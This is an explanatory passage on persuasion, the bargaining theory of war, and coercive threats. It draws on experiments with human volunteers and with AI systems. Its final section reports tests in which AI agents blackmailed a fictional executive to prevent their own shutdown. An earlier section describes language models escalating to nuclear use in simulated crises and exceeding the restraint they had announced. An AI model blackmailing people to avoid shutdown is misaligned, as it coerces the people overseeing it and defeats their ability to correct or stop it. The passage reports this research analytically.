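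When one model learned both roles by bargaining with itself, prices mostly moved in the seller's favour rather than settling at an equal split, and some deals failed. In one case, which used the more aggressive method and let only the buyer know both limits, the share of the surplus realised fell from 90% to 83%.

The price changes are firmer evidence than the honesty scores. In an example the researchers chose, the messages before and after training were nearly identical pleasantries, and only the offers had become harsher. The judge saw both the offers and the messages, so it may have counted some hard bargaining as dishonesty. Scaling the reward differently also halved the drop in honesty for buyers trained with the more aggressive method, though training for profit alone lowered the buyers' scores with either scaling.

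### Persuasion and manipulation

Someone can persuade a person without manipulating them, by giving true and relevant reasons that may leave the person better off. Manipulation, as defined earlier, leaves the target worse off. Researchers who measure only how far people change their minds therefore can't distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion.

In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured such changes in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy, such as keeping the monarchy, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated the policy again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The researchers did not tell participants whether their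 partner was human. They told the six AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to persuade mainly with information.

Compared with the neutral chat, ordinary online workers shifted opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite competitive debaters by 8.3. The AI systems shifted opinions by 8.2, 5.9 and 4.6 points more than these groups, respectively. The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their earlier conversations. After the coaching, the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

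The lead disappeared when the researchers made the AI match the debaters' message length and speed, with about 51 words per message and a delay of about 92 seconds. Without these limits, it wrote 294 words per message almost at once. The limits also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of humans and AI systems, those that made more such claims shifted opinions more. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the volume of information probably explains much of the AI's advantage. However, the limits changed length, speed and content together, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered most. Typing also put the human persuaders at a disadvantage they would not have in a spoken negotiation.

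Whether those claims informed or misled people depends on their accuracy, which varied widely. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. According to a later revision of the study, people could not spot inaccurate claims. Even accurate claims can mislead someone who forgets that the persuader chose them to support one side, just as the prosecutor's honest evidence would mislead an inattentive judge.

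In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a company that had raised money for Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. In the June version of the study, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.4 pence compared with the neutral chat, and the AI increased it by 17.2 pence. The gap between them was 10.8 pence in that version and 14.7 pence in the later revision. Leaving participants with less money doesn't make the appeal manipulative, because they may have wanted to help once they knew what a donation could do.

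The stakes were also far smaller than in most negotiations. In a follow-up survey in September 2026, about four to ten months after the typical conversation, the changes in opinion had shrunk substantially for both human and AI persuaders, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. In a negotiation, such fading would protect only a party that could still withdraw from the deal.

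## Why do disputes turn into fights that leave both sides worse off?

A car dealer and a buyer who fail to agree miss a possible gain, but two governments that fail to agree over a border may go to war, which destroys part of what each already has. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why governments don't avoid these losses by agreeing beforehand on terms close to what the war would probably produce. He wrote about states, but noted that economists had reasoned the same way about lawsuits that go to trial.

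### Deals that beat fighting

Suppose two sides dispute a territory worth 1 to each of them. The first side would win a war with probability 0.6, the winner would take everything, and each side would lose 0.1 from the fighting itself. On average, the first side would get 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from a war and the second would get 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Any split that gives the first side between 0.5 and 0.7 is therefore better than war for both. In general, this bargaining range runs from *p* − *c*1 to *p* + *c*2, where *p* is the first side's chance of winning and *c*1 and *c*2 are the two sides' losses from fighting. War is each side's outside option, and the surplus is the 0.2 they save by not fighting.

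A stronger army shifts the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war, but doesn't eliminate it. If the first side's chance of winning were 0.9, the range would run from 0.8 to 1. The second side would have to accept a harsh peace, but would still prefer it to war. Such a range also exists when one side expects to gain by fighting. If, at the original odds, the first side held only 0.3 of the territory, war would bring it 0.2 more on average, but the second side would do better to hand over slightly more than 0.2 than to fight.

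Fearon's result needs three assumptions. Each side has one true probability of winning, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Neither side prefers a gamble to a certain share with the same average value. The sides can divide the territory at any point. In the model, *c* is a side's cost of fighting relative to the value it places on the territory, so a government that cares intensely about a province can have a low *c* even if it expects heavy casualties.

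### Gambling on the other side's costs

Often only one side knows how much a war would hurt it. Suppose the first side would accept as little as 0.55 rather than fight if its cost of war is 0.05, or as little as 0.35 if its cost is 0.25. The second side, whose own cost is still 0.1, doesn't know which cost the first side faces and can make one final offer. The table gives what the second side would receive.

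| Offer to the first side | If the first side's cost is 0.25 | If the first side's cost is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.45, peace | 0.45, peace |
| 0.35 | 0.65, peace | 0.30, war |

Let *q* be the probability that the first side has the high cost. If the second side offers 0.35, it gets 0.65*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) on average, or 0.3 + 0.35*q*. This is more than the safe 0.45 whenever *q* is above 3/7, or about 43%. If the two costs are equally likely, the second side makes the low offer, gets 0.475 on average, and ends up at war half the time.

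*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) describes this as a risk-return trade-off: a more generous offer makes war less likely but leaves less for the side that makes it. A seller making a single final offer faces the same trade-off, but here a refusal also starts a fight that costs the two sides a combined 0.15. A side with more to lose from war takes less risk, so if war would cost the second side 0.5, it would make the low offer only if *q* were above about 73%.

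Someone who knew everything the second side knew could explain its offer but not predict whether war would follow. *War Is in the Error Term* argues on similar grounds that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. It compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

### Why the two sides don't just tell each other

A first side with the low cost could prevent the war by saying so, if the second side believed it. But a first side with the high cost would gain 0.20 by making the same claim. Fearon showed that in this kind of bargaining, cheap talk changes neither the demand nor the risk of war, as long as the side making the demand does not choose at random between demands. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning had little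 effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had written three days earlier that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

The two sides may also disagree about who would win. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty. Those probabilities add up to nearly 1.5, so no split could satisfy both governments unless their combined losses from fighting came to about half the value of the stake. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and knew how far reforms and training had improved its own army. Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan if it boasted about these advantages, and Japan would have made winning harder by revealing how it planned to win.

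An act that risks war can be more convincing than a statement. Suppose that if both sides knew the first side's cost of fighting, they would split the savings from peace equally. The first side would then get 0.625 if its cost were low and 0.525 if it were high. Suppose also that it can mobilise its army, which leads to war by accident with probability *r*. A high-cost side that mobilised to pass as a low-cost one would expect 0.625 − 0.275*r*. Once *r* reaches 4/11, that is no more than the 0.525 it would get without bluffing. A low-cost side would still expect about 0.60 at that risk, more than the 0.55 it would get from a war. It can therefore prove its willingness to fight, but only by accepting a more than one-in-three chance of war. Fearon concluded that costly signals do not generally remove the danger of miscalculation and can even increase it.

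Private information is a weaker explanation for wars that go on for years. Powell cites Fearon's later observation that after a few years of civil war, each side usually has an accurate idea of the other's strength and determination. Yet of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Powell also questions whether uncertainty explains Britain's decision to fight in 1939. In the basic model, a side that knows exactly what its opponent would accept always prefers conceding that much to fighting. But Britain made growing concessions while it was unsure what Hitler wanted, and went to war after it became more confident that he wanted more than it was willing to give.

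### When power is about to shift

War can break out even when neither side has private information. Suppose the prize is worth 1 in each of two periods, and whoever wins a war in the first period keeps it for both. If they fight, each side loses 0.1 once. The declining side has a 0.7 probability of winning a war now, but only 0.3 in the second period. Both sides know all of this, and the rising side makes the offers.

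1. If the declining side fights now, it gets 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 on average.
2. If it waits, a war in the second period would be worth only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to it. The rising side will therefore offer it 0.2, and it will accept.
3. The most the rising side can offer in the first period is the whole prize, 1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.2 to the declining side, and it attacks.

| | Declining side | Rising side |
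|---|---|---|
| War now | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Whole prize now, 0.2 later | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Whole prize now, 0.4 later | 1.4 | 0.6 |

Both sides would prefer the arrangement in the last row to war. The rising side has reason to promise it, since otherwise it will be attacked and left with 0.5. But by the second period, the danger of that attack has passed. The rising side can then offer only 0.2 of the 0.4 it promised, and the declining side would get no more by fighting. Both sides can work this out in advance, so the declining side does not believe the promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

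As Fearon points out, the declining side in this account attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects the other side to attack. The declining side doesn't have to suspect the rising side of unusual greed. It also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight in the second period over anything less than 0.4, the rising side would keep the promise and neither side would need to fight in the first.

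Making war more costly does not necessarily prevent it. If the cost to each side doubled to 0.2, war now would be worth 1.2 to the declining side, but peace would be worth only 1.1, because the higher cost would also weaken its threat to fight in the second period. In this example, the declining side prefers peace only if its cost of war exceeds 0.4. A smaller shift in power helps more. If, at the original cost, the declining side's chance of winning fell only to 0.5, the best peace would be worth 1.4 and it would not attack. The rising side might therefore gain by giving away some of its future strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. Under this practice, states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too.

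Fearon also found this reasoning among German leaders in 1914, who feared that a stronger Russia would press harder in the Balkans. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. The German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, so Fearon thinks the fear of decline made them more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself.

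### First strikes and strategic ground

A promise not to attack can also fail because attacking first brings an advantage. In the earlier example, the territory is worth 1 and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. If the first side would win with probability 0.75 by striking first and 0.45 if the other struck first, it needs at least 0.65 of the territory to make a surprise attack unattractive. The second side will refrain only if the first gets no more than 0.55. No split satisfies both conditions, although both sides would prefer many splits to war if they could enforce them. This happens whenever the difference between the two probabilities (here 0.3) exceeds the combined losses from fighting (here 0.2). Repeated dealings do not solve the problem as they can in the prisoner's dilemma, because a side destroyed by a surprise attack cannot retaliate in the next round.

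Fearon doubted that this extreme case occurs often. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in striking first, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then. He thought the advantage of striking first more plausibly narrows the range of deals both sides would accept, leaving less room for other mistakes.

Concessions can also shift power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. Finland refused, largely because it feared Stalin would use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Powell argues that preventive attacks, first strikes and disputes over strategic ground all arise because power can shift quickly by a large amount. Powell (2004) had earlier identified a common commitment problem in models of coups, secessionist civil wars and wars between states.

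### Stakes that seem impossible to divide

Two sides may fight because the prize cannot be divided, as when two princes claim the same throne. The first side's share must then be 0 or 1, and neither falls in the range from 0.5 to 0.7 that both sides prefer to war. Fearon accepted this explanation in principle but doubted that it accounts for many wars, because the side that gets the throne can compensate the other with money, land or concessions on another issue. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war. The sides could also draw lots. A lottery that gives the first side a 60% chance of the throne is worth 0.6 to it and 0.4 to the other, which is 0.1 more for each than war. Mafia families have apparently divided construction contracts by lottery to avoid fighting over them.

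The loser must still accept the result. If the first side loses the draw, it has nothing, but fighting would still bring it 0.5 on average. Powell therefore regards disputes over indivisible stakes as commitment problems, in which both sides prefer some deals to war but cannot bind themselves to honour them. Fearon usually attributed the lack of such compromises to domestic politics. Alternating kings might have settled the quarrel over the Spanish throne that led to the Franco-Prussian War, but no court or public would have accepted the arrangement.

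### Commitment problems in the laboratory

Historical records rarely show how likely leaders thought they were to face the same opponent again, but in an experiment the researcher can set that likelihood. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) had pairs of volunteers divide a resource worth 1 point, or one dollar, in each round. The rising player proposed a split, and the declining player could accept it or force a lottery that cost each of them 0.2 points. The declining player had a 70% chance of winning the lottery in the first round and a 30% chance in every later round. The winner received the whole resource for as long as the match lasted.

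After each round, the match continued with probability 0.7 in some sessions and 0.3 in others. Both players knew all these numbers. At 0.7, forcing the lottery at once was worth 2.13 points on average to the declining player, while peace was worth at most 1.56, even if the rising player gave up the entire first round. Theory therefore predicts a fight every time. At 0.3, the lottery was worth only 0.80 and peace could be worth up to 1.07, so an offer of about 0.73 in the first round should prevent a fight. A higher chance of further rounds thus makes peace harder here, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it usually makes cooperation easier.

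Tingley tested 36 people in each condition. Each played once against each of the 11 others in their session, and then the whole series was repeated. These are the shares of first-round offers that declining players refused:

| Offers | Series | Continuation chance 0.7 | Continuation chance 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | First | 54% | 55% |
| All | Second | 63% | 51% |
| 0.7 or more | First | 43% | 24% |
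| 0.7 or more | Second | 61% | 35% |

The overall difference appeared only in the second series and was statistically weak (*p* = 0.08 in a one-sided test). It was much clearer among generous offers, where the theory predicts the largest effect. Comparing all offers also understates the effect, because declining players refused more often when the match was likely to last, even though rising players offered more.

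The results were far from the predicted 100% and 0%. Proposers caused part of the excess conflict in the short matches by offering too little, an average of 0.63 in the second series. A declining player who wants to earn the most should refuse anything below about 0.73. Even an offer of 0.70 is slightly too low, so some of the refusals in the last row were sound choices. In the long matches, players who accepted generous offers gave up money, perhaps because they did not think ahead to the later rounds. The difference between the conditions grew, which suggests that people needed practice to see the problem.

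A second experiment examined a different source of commitment problems. In *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (2014), McBride and Skaperdas studied opponents who cannot make binding agreements about arms and whose future positions depend heavily on whether they fight or settle. As the model predicts, volunteers were more likely to choose destructive conflict when the future mattered more. *The Costs of Conflict* challenges the assumption in such models that the damage from a fight does not depend on how heavily the sides have armed. In its model, cooperation becomes more likely if more arms mean more damage. In *Why Go to Court?* (2014), McBride, Skaperdas and Pi-Han Tsai extend the reasoning to lawsuits, arguing that a costly and risky trial can be rational even when neither litigant has private information.

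### Leaders who misjudge or profit

Many wars look less calculated than these models suggest. Leaders may believe their own propaganda, or order a war whose costs fall on soldiers and taxpayers. The bargaining model can account for both. In the original example, suppose the first side believes its chance of winning is 0.75 and the second believes its own chance is 0.5. The first then insists on at least 0.65 and the second will concede at most 0.60, so they fight. Misjudgement eliminates the bargaining range only if the two sides' combined overconfidence exceeds their combined costs.

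If a leader bears none of the losses from fighting, the range of deals both sides would accept narrows but does not disappear. The first side's leader would then demand at least 0.6, and the second side would still concede up to 0.7. To prefer war to every deal the other side would accept, he must gain more than 0.1 from the fighting itself, for instance by staying in office. The other side might still try to compensate him for accepting a deal, though it can be hard to offer a foreign leader political survival.

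Fearon replied that nobody can judge how much irrationality or private gain contributes to war without first working out when rational leaders who bear the costs would fight. He did not claim that irrationality and private gain matter less than the causes he analysed. In Tingley's experiment, each player paid for their own fights, so private gain at others' expense cannot explain the refusals, though confusion might explain some of them.

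Fearon also identified evidence against part of his own account. If private information about military strength often caused wars, a leader whose opponent refused to back down should sometimes conclude that the opponent is stronger than expected. He knew of no clear case in the record of any international crisis, although leaders very often revise their views of an opponent's willingness to fight. He therefore suggested that disagreements about who would win may come more from the difficulty of predicting how a war will go than from military secrets.

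## When do threats work, and what do they cost?

In Fearon's model, each side can go to war if it dislikes the terms on offer. A coercer uses the prospect of harm more directly, by demanding something and threatening damage if the target refuses. The coercer usually prefers not to carry out the threat, so the losses from a threat depend largely on how often targets refuse and what happens when they do.

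### The target's calculation

Suppose a gang demands money from a shopkeeper and threatens to do $100 of damage to his shop. He thinks there is a 50% chance they would do it, so refusing would cost him $50 on average. If paying were sure to end the matter, he would pay up to $50. But he also thinks there is a 60% chance that he will face the same danger again after paying. Paying would therefore only reduce his expected loss from damage to 0.6 × $50, or $30, so he would pay at most $20.

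In general, let *H* be the harm, *p* the chance that the coercer carries out the threat, and *r* the chance that the same danger returns after the target complies. Yielding is then worth

*H* × *p* × (1 − *r*),

and a target that cares only about its expected losses yields if the demand costs it less than that. With a harm of 100, the most the shopkeeper would pay is:

| Chance that the gang carries out the threat | Chance that the danger returns after payment | Most he would pay |
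|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 20 |
| 100% | 60% | 40 |
| 50% | 0% | 50 |
| 90% | 80% | 18 |

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that coercion needs both a credible threat of punishment for refusing and a credible assurance of restraint for complying. In the example of a gang extorting a shopkeeper, making the threat certain doubles what the gang can demand. Convincing the shopkeeper that the gang will not come back after being paid raises the amount by even more, although the threat is no more believable than before.

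Making a threat more believable can make a promise of restraint less believable, as in the last row of the table. When a gang turns up with twenty men and a can of petrol, its threat is more credible, but its victims have less reason to trust its promise to stay away. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, calls this the assurance dilemma and illustrates it with efforts to stop nuclear weapons programmes in South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. He argues that coercion often fails because targets fear they will be punished even if they comply. Giving up a weapons programme may also leave a government less able to resist the next demand.

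In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrent threats, which are meant to stop the target from doing something, from compellent threats, which are meant to make it give something up or change what it is doing. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) lists several reasons why scholars expect compelling to be harder than deterring. Schelling thought compellent threats are less believable because the coercer has to make the first move. Others have argued that giving in to a compellent threat invites further demands and is more humiliating, and that people resist losing what they have more strongly than they pursue gains.

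The distinction between deterrence and compellence depends on a baseline, as does the distinction between threats and offers. In the 1950s, Americans saw their country's threats against China as deterrence, because the threats protected Taiwan from attack. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Stein argued that for China they were compellence, because they forced Beijing to accept the division of its country.

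### Making a threat believable

Carrying out a threat usually harms the coercer too. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton (2020) lists the resources spent on doing the harm and the risk of retaliation or legal action. Once the target has refused, the coercer would often do better not to carry out the threat. A target that realizes this can ignore the threat, just as a bargainer in Rubinstein's model can ignore the other side's vow to refuse a good offer.

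Schelling's answer was that a coercer can gain by removing its own freedom to back down. The usual illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. With Clifton's payoffs, the first number in each cell is the first driver's:

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| First driver goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

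Going straight is worthwhile for a driver only if the chance that the other also goes straight is below 10%. But if the first driver visibly throws out the steering wheel, the second must choose between swerving (−1) and crashing (−10), and swerves. The first driver wins by giving up the option to swerve, but this works only if the other driver sees it in time and can still swerve. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

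Each driver therefore has a reason to commit first, and Clifton warns that AI systems, or the people who oversee them, could similarly race to commit to threats. Observing each other might help, because each side could notice the other preparing a dangerous commitment. But it could also make matters worse, because throwing out the steering wheel only helps a driver if the other driver can see it. Clifton notes that the law usually limits such commitments between people. For example, a person generally can't arrange to be jailed for failing to carry out a threat.

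When carrying out a threat would ruin both sides, a coercer can threaten to create a risk of that harm rather than to inflict it outright. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* applies this idea to nuclear weapons. No state would deliberately launch a strategic nuclear strike on an opponent able to strike back unless its own existence were at stake. But any conventional war between nuclear powers might escalate by accident, and the paper argues that this risk is what keeps the peace.

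Suppose each side would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war, and a border clash has a 2% chance of leading to one. Each side's expected loss from the clash is then 20. A government that would never accept a loss of 1,000 for a stake worth 50 might accept an expected loss of 20, so its threat to start the clash is believable. The other government would rather concede something worth 15 than face that risk. The danger adds up if governments keep using this method and the other side keeps refusing, since ten such clashes would have about an 18% chance of leading to at least one nuclear war.

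### Refusing for the sake of reputation

A target may refuse a demand it could easily afford because paying would invite demands from others who are watching. Suppose the gang asks the shopkeeper for only 10. He would pay up to 20 if this were the only gang in town. Now suppose two other gangs will each collect 10 from him if he pays the first, and will leave him alone if he refuses. Paying would cost him 10 to the first gang, 20 to the other two and an expected 30 from a return visit. That total of 60 is more than the 50 that refusing costs him on average, so he refuses.

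The first gang could allow for this and, if only one other gang were watching, still get up to 10. Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, similarly argues that a state making a threat can, if it recognises the damage to the target's reputation, make up for it with a smaller demand or a payment in return. Even a target that cares about its reputation will then yield.

Sechser argues that this is harder for strong states. A challenger's strength raises the reputational stakes, so the target has more reason to stand firm. According to *Goliath's Curse*, military strength also adds to the challenger's information problems. A strong state that underestimates how much yielding would damage the target's reputation will ask for too much. This is the risk-return trade-off from the bargaining model of war, except that the challenger is uncertain about this damage rather than about the target's cost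 of fighting.

Coercers also have reputations to protect. If a gang walks away from a shopkeeper who refuses to pay, other shopkeepers may stop paying, so the gang may wreck his shop even at a loss. When both sides expect to face more opponents later, each has a reason to hold out over a sum that neither would otherwise fight about.

### Gates on a one-lane road

In *The Effect of Threat upon Interpersonal Bargaining* (1960), Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss tested whether being able to harm the other side helps bargainers. Two volunteers each ran an imaginary trucking company and earned 60 cents per trip, minus a cent for every second it took. The short route included a one-lane stretch that their trucks had to cross in opposite directions, so one had to wait for the other. Either player could take a longer road instead, at a loss. They could not talk to each other.

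In some pairs, one player or both had a gate that could close the one-lane road to the other's truck. These are the average totals over 20 trips, in dollars:

| | First player | Second player | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has a gate | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Only the first has a gate | −1.2 | −2.9 | −4.1 |
| Both have gates | −4.1 | −4.7 | −8.8 |

When only one player had a gate, that player did better than their partner but worse than players did when there were no gates. The partner lost less than players did when both had gates. *The Face of Bargaining* gives the same ranking. Pairs had the most difficulty agreeing when both players could threaten, had somewhat less when only one could, and did best when neither could.

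Deutsch and Krauss then let players talk over headphones, in an experiment described in *Negotiation In Psychology* (2023). Talking made no significant difference to players' earnings, and those who talked more did not earn more.

The original experiment was weakened by its use of imaginary money. Players may have cared more about not giving way to a stranger than about losing four imaginary dollars. When Philip Gallo ran a version of the game with real money in 1966, pairs cooperated more than those playing for imaginary money. The design also combines threatening with doing harm, because a player without headphones could not say "let me through or I will close the gate", and could only close it. The experiment is therefore better evidence about giving people a means of harming each other than about threats. Closing a gate also did little damage each time, so fear that the other player would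 close theirs was a weak reason for a player to leave their own open.

Lawler, Ford and Blegen (1988), in *Coercive Capability in Conflict*, tested what happens when the possible harm is larger. Their volunteers could exchange offers, threaten each other and impose punishments, so a threat was separate from carrying it out. The researchers varied how much harm each side could do and compared two theories:

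| | Bilateral deterrence | Conflict spiral |
|---|---|---|
| Equal power, and both can do more harm | Fewer punitive tactics | More punitive tactics |
| Unequal rather than equal power | More punitive tactics | Fewer punitive tactics |

In bilateral deterrence theory, each side holds back because it fears retaliation, and a stronger side has less to fear. In conflict spiral theory, each side expects the other to use its weapons, so it uses its own first. Two experiments supported bilateral deterrence and generally contradicted the conflict spiral.

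This seems to conflict with the trucking game, where pairs with two gates did worst. The size of the harm could explain the difference. A small means of retaliation may provoke the other side without deterring it, while a large one deters it. The outcomes also differ, since Deutsch and Krauss counted money, while Lawler and colleagues' theories concern how often people use punitive tactics. If each punishment does three times as much harm but players punish each other half as often, the total damage still rises by half.

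Weapons also cost money when nobody uses them. In a game reported by Abbink (2019), two players could buy weapons in every round. The player with more weapons could pay to strike, which almost wiped out the other's future earnings and removed their ability to strike back. A balance of power was effective in keeping the peace. Deterrence was stronger when neither player could see how many weapons the other had, perhaps because a would-be attacker could not be sure of having more. Letting the players trade reduced the risk of an attack but did not necessarily stop them from spending heavily on weapons.

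### Military demands between states

Sechser compiled 210 cases from 1918 to 2001 in which a state demanded a material change from another and threatened military force. He left out implicit demands and demands made during a war. The target complied in full in 87 cases, or 41.4%. This rate understates how often threats gained something, because he counted partial compliance as failure when calculating it.

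If the challenger outspent its target on arms, as it did in most of the cases, its threat was less likely to succeed:

| | Number of threats | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger spends more on its military | 163 | 36.2% |
| Challenger spends less | 47 | 59.6% |
| Challenger has nuclear weapons and target does not | 33 | 18.2% |
| No such nuclear advantage | 177 | 45.8% |
| Challenger mobilises or displays its forces | 162 | 50.0% |
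| No mobilisation or display | 48 | 12.5% |

The first four rows fit Sechser's argument that targets worry more about their reputation when the challenger is strong. They also fit Pauly's argument about assurances, since a target has more reason to fear a second demand from a much stronger state. The success rates alone don't establish either explanation, and Sechser presents these comparisons only as a first look that does not account for other differences between the cases. He also notes that Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal, by contrast, found that states with nuclear superiority win crises more often. Only one of the six successes by nuclear challengers against non-nuclear targets, the Soviet threat to France over Suez in 1956, plausibly involved a threat to use nuclear weapons.

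The last two rows fit the theory of costly signals, because moving an army takes more resources than making a verbal threat. But a government that cares most about an issue, and would fight over it, is more likely to mobilise, so the target might have yielded even if it had not mobilised.

Threats also succeed too rarely to be worth making unless the challenger loses little by carrying them out or abandoning them. At a success rate of 41.4%, a challenger that carries out every threat its target refuses breaks even only if it loses no more than about 0.7 of what it hoped to gain each time it does so. The challenger may still get what it wanted by force, as the United States and its allies did when they drove Iraq out of Kuwait after Saddam Hussein had refused to leave, but then it has to fight a war. Some challengers may even want a refusal. Austrian leaders made harsh demands of Serbia in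 July 1914, hoping Serbia would reject them and give Austria a public justification for war.

### The threats that nobody has to make

These success rates leave out disputes in which the weaker side gave way before it was threatened, because it feared the consequences of refusing. Suppose a strong state has 100 disputes with its neighbours. In 70 of them, the neighbour gives way without being asked. The strong state makes threats in the other 30, and the neighbour complies in 10. The recorded success rate is 33%, although the strong state got its way in 80 of the 100 disputes.

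A weak state, by contrast, might make threats only when it has an unusual advantage, such as a target busy with another war. If six of ten such threats succeed, its recorded success rate is 60%. These invented figures are close to the rates for strong and weak challengers in Sechser's data, but in this example strength doesn't make any particular threat less effective.

Sechser acknowledges that some of the most important deterrent threats work without anyone stating them. He expects this to distort data on compellent threats less, because a demand for a specific action is hard to hint at. A neighbour can easily guess that it should not invade, but not which province it should hand over. This reasonably answers the first half of the example, but not the second, in which weak states threaten only when they expect to win.

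In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) account for selection in their theory of nuclear threats. If leaders already considered both sides' nuclear forces when deciding to enter a crisis, those forces should have less influence on how it ends. A large nuclear advantage should help when leaders had not considered it beforehand. They find that nuclear compellence succeeds about 30% of the time and that some of the successes generally fit these conditions.

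### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both models announced what they intended to do, then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Because the games were simulated, Payne could record every threat and the models' private reasoning behind it.

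The models made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats, so the overall figure mostly reflects that model. Claude Sonnet 4 made only 34 and backed its words with action more consistently, yet opponents de-escalated after almost the same share, 29%. Payne does not compare these figures with how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them, so they cannot show whether the threats had any effect.

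Using nuclear weapons also rarely made opponents back down. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and Payne puts the rate of de-escalation afterwards at 18% in one passage and 14% in another. In about 650 choices, no model selected any of the eight options that involved a concession. The most conciliatory action the models chose was returning all forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times.

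The rules and instructions gave the models little reason to concede. Whichever side chose the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats of strategic nuclear attack counted fully towards territory only after somebody had used a nuclear weapon. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not affect who won. The instructions for one scenario included a warning that backing down would lead allies to defect, and those for another included a call for "decisive nuclear action". In terms of the shopkeeper's calculation, a model stood to lose a lot by yielding, and most of the harm that a real government would fear did not count against it.

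But the models behaved differently under the same rules, so the rules don't explain everything. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the scenario about allies, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. In the deadline games, whoever held more territory at the end won, so a player that was behind on the last turn had nothing to lose by escalating. Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

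Some games also show the danger of leaving something to chance. Payne's program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, to represent accidents. GPT-5.2 once chose a final warning and once chose a series of tactical strikes, both short of all-out nuclear war, and the program turned both into attacks on the opponent's capital and cities. Gemini 3 Flash chose such an attack deliberately in one game.

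Payne's conclusion that high mutual credibility can speed up a conflict is based on a single game, in which two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that rated each other as credible reached nuclear use by turn 4. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other as highly credible, but held out for 40 turns. The content of the signals that each side believed seems to have mattered more than the level of credibility. Opponents believed GPT-5.2 when it signalled restraint, and took advantage of it. Claude Sonnet 4 usually did what it announced when the stakes were low, but when they were higher it went beyond its announced action in 60 to 70% of cases, which would make any assurance from it hard to trust.

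No people played these games. Payne cites a 2024 experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The experts were also only in a simulation, but they knew what a real war would mean for them. Neither study can show how a government would respond to a threat from an AI system, or how a model would advise a government whose cities were at risk.

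### Blackmail tests

In June 2025 Anthropic, which develops Claude, published tests of whether AI agents would make threats of their own. In one test, a model managed a fictional company's email, and the messages showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Anthropic wrote, in a passage reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), that models from every major provider it tested showed some willingness to do harm of this kind. It added that it knew of no such case in real use.

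The tests measured how often models made threats, not whether the threats would have worked, since the executive was fictional and never had to decide how to respond. A real executive would have had good reason to doubt any promise of silence, because an agent that still knows the secret can use it again the next time somebody wants to shut it down. He could also have switched the agent off at once, unless it had already arranged for the message to go out. The researchers built the scenario to give the model a motive, a damaging secret and few other ways to prevent the shutdown, so the percentages do not estimate how often an agent in an ordinary office would resort to blackmail.

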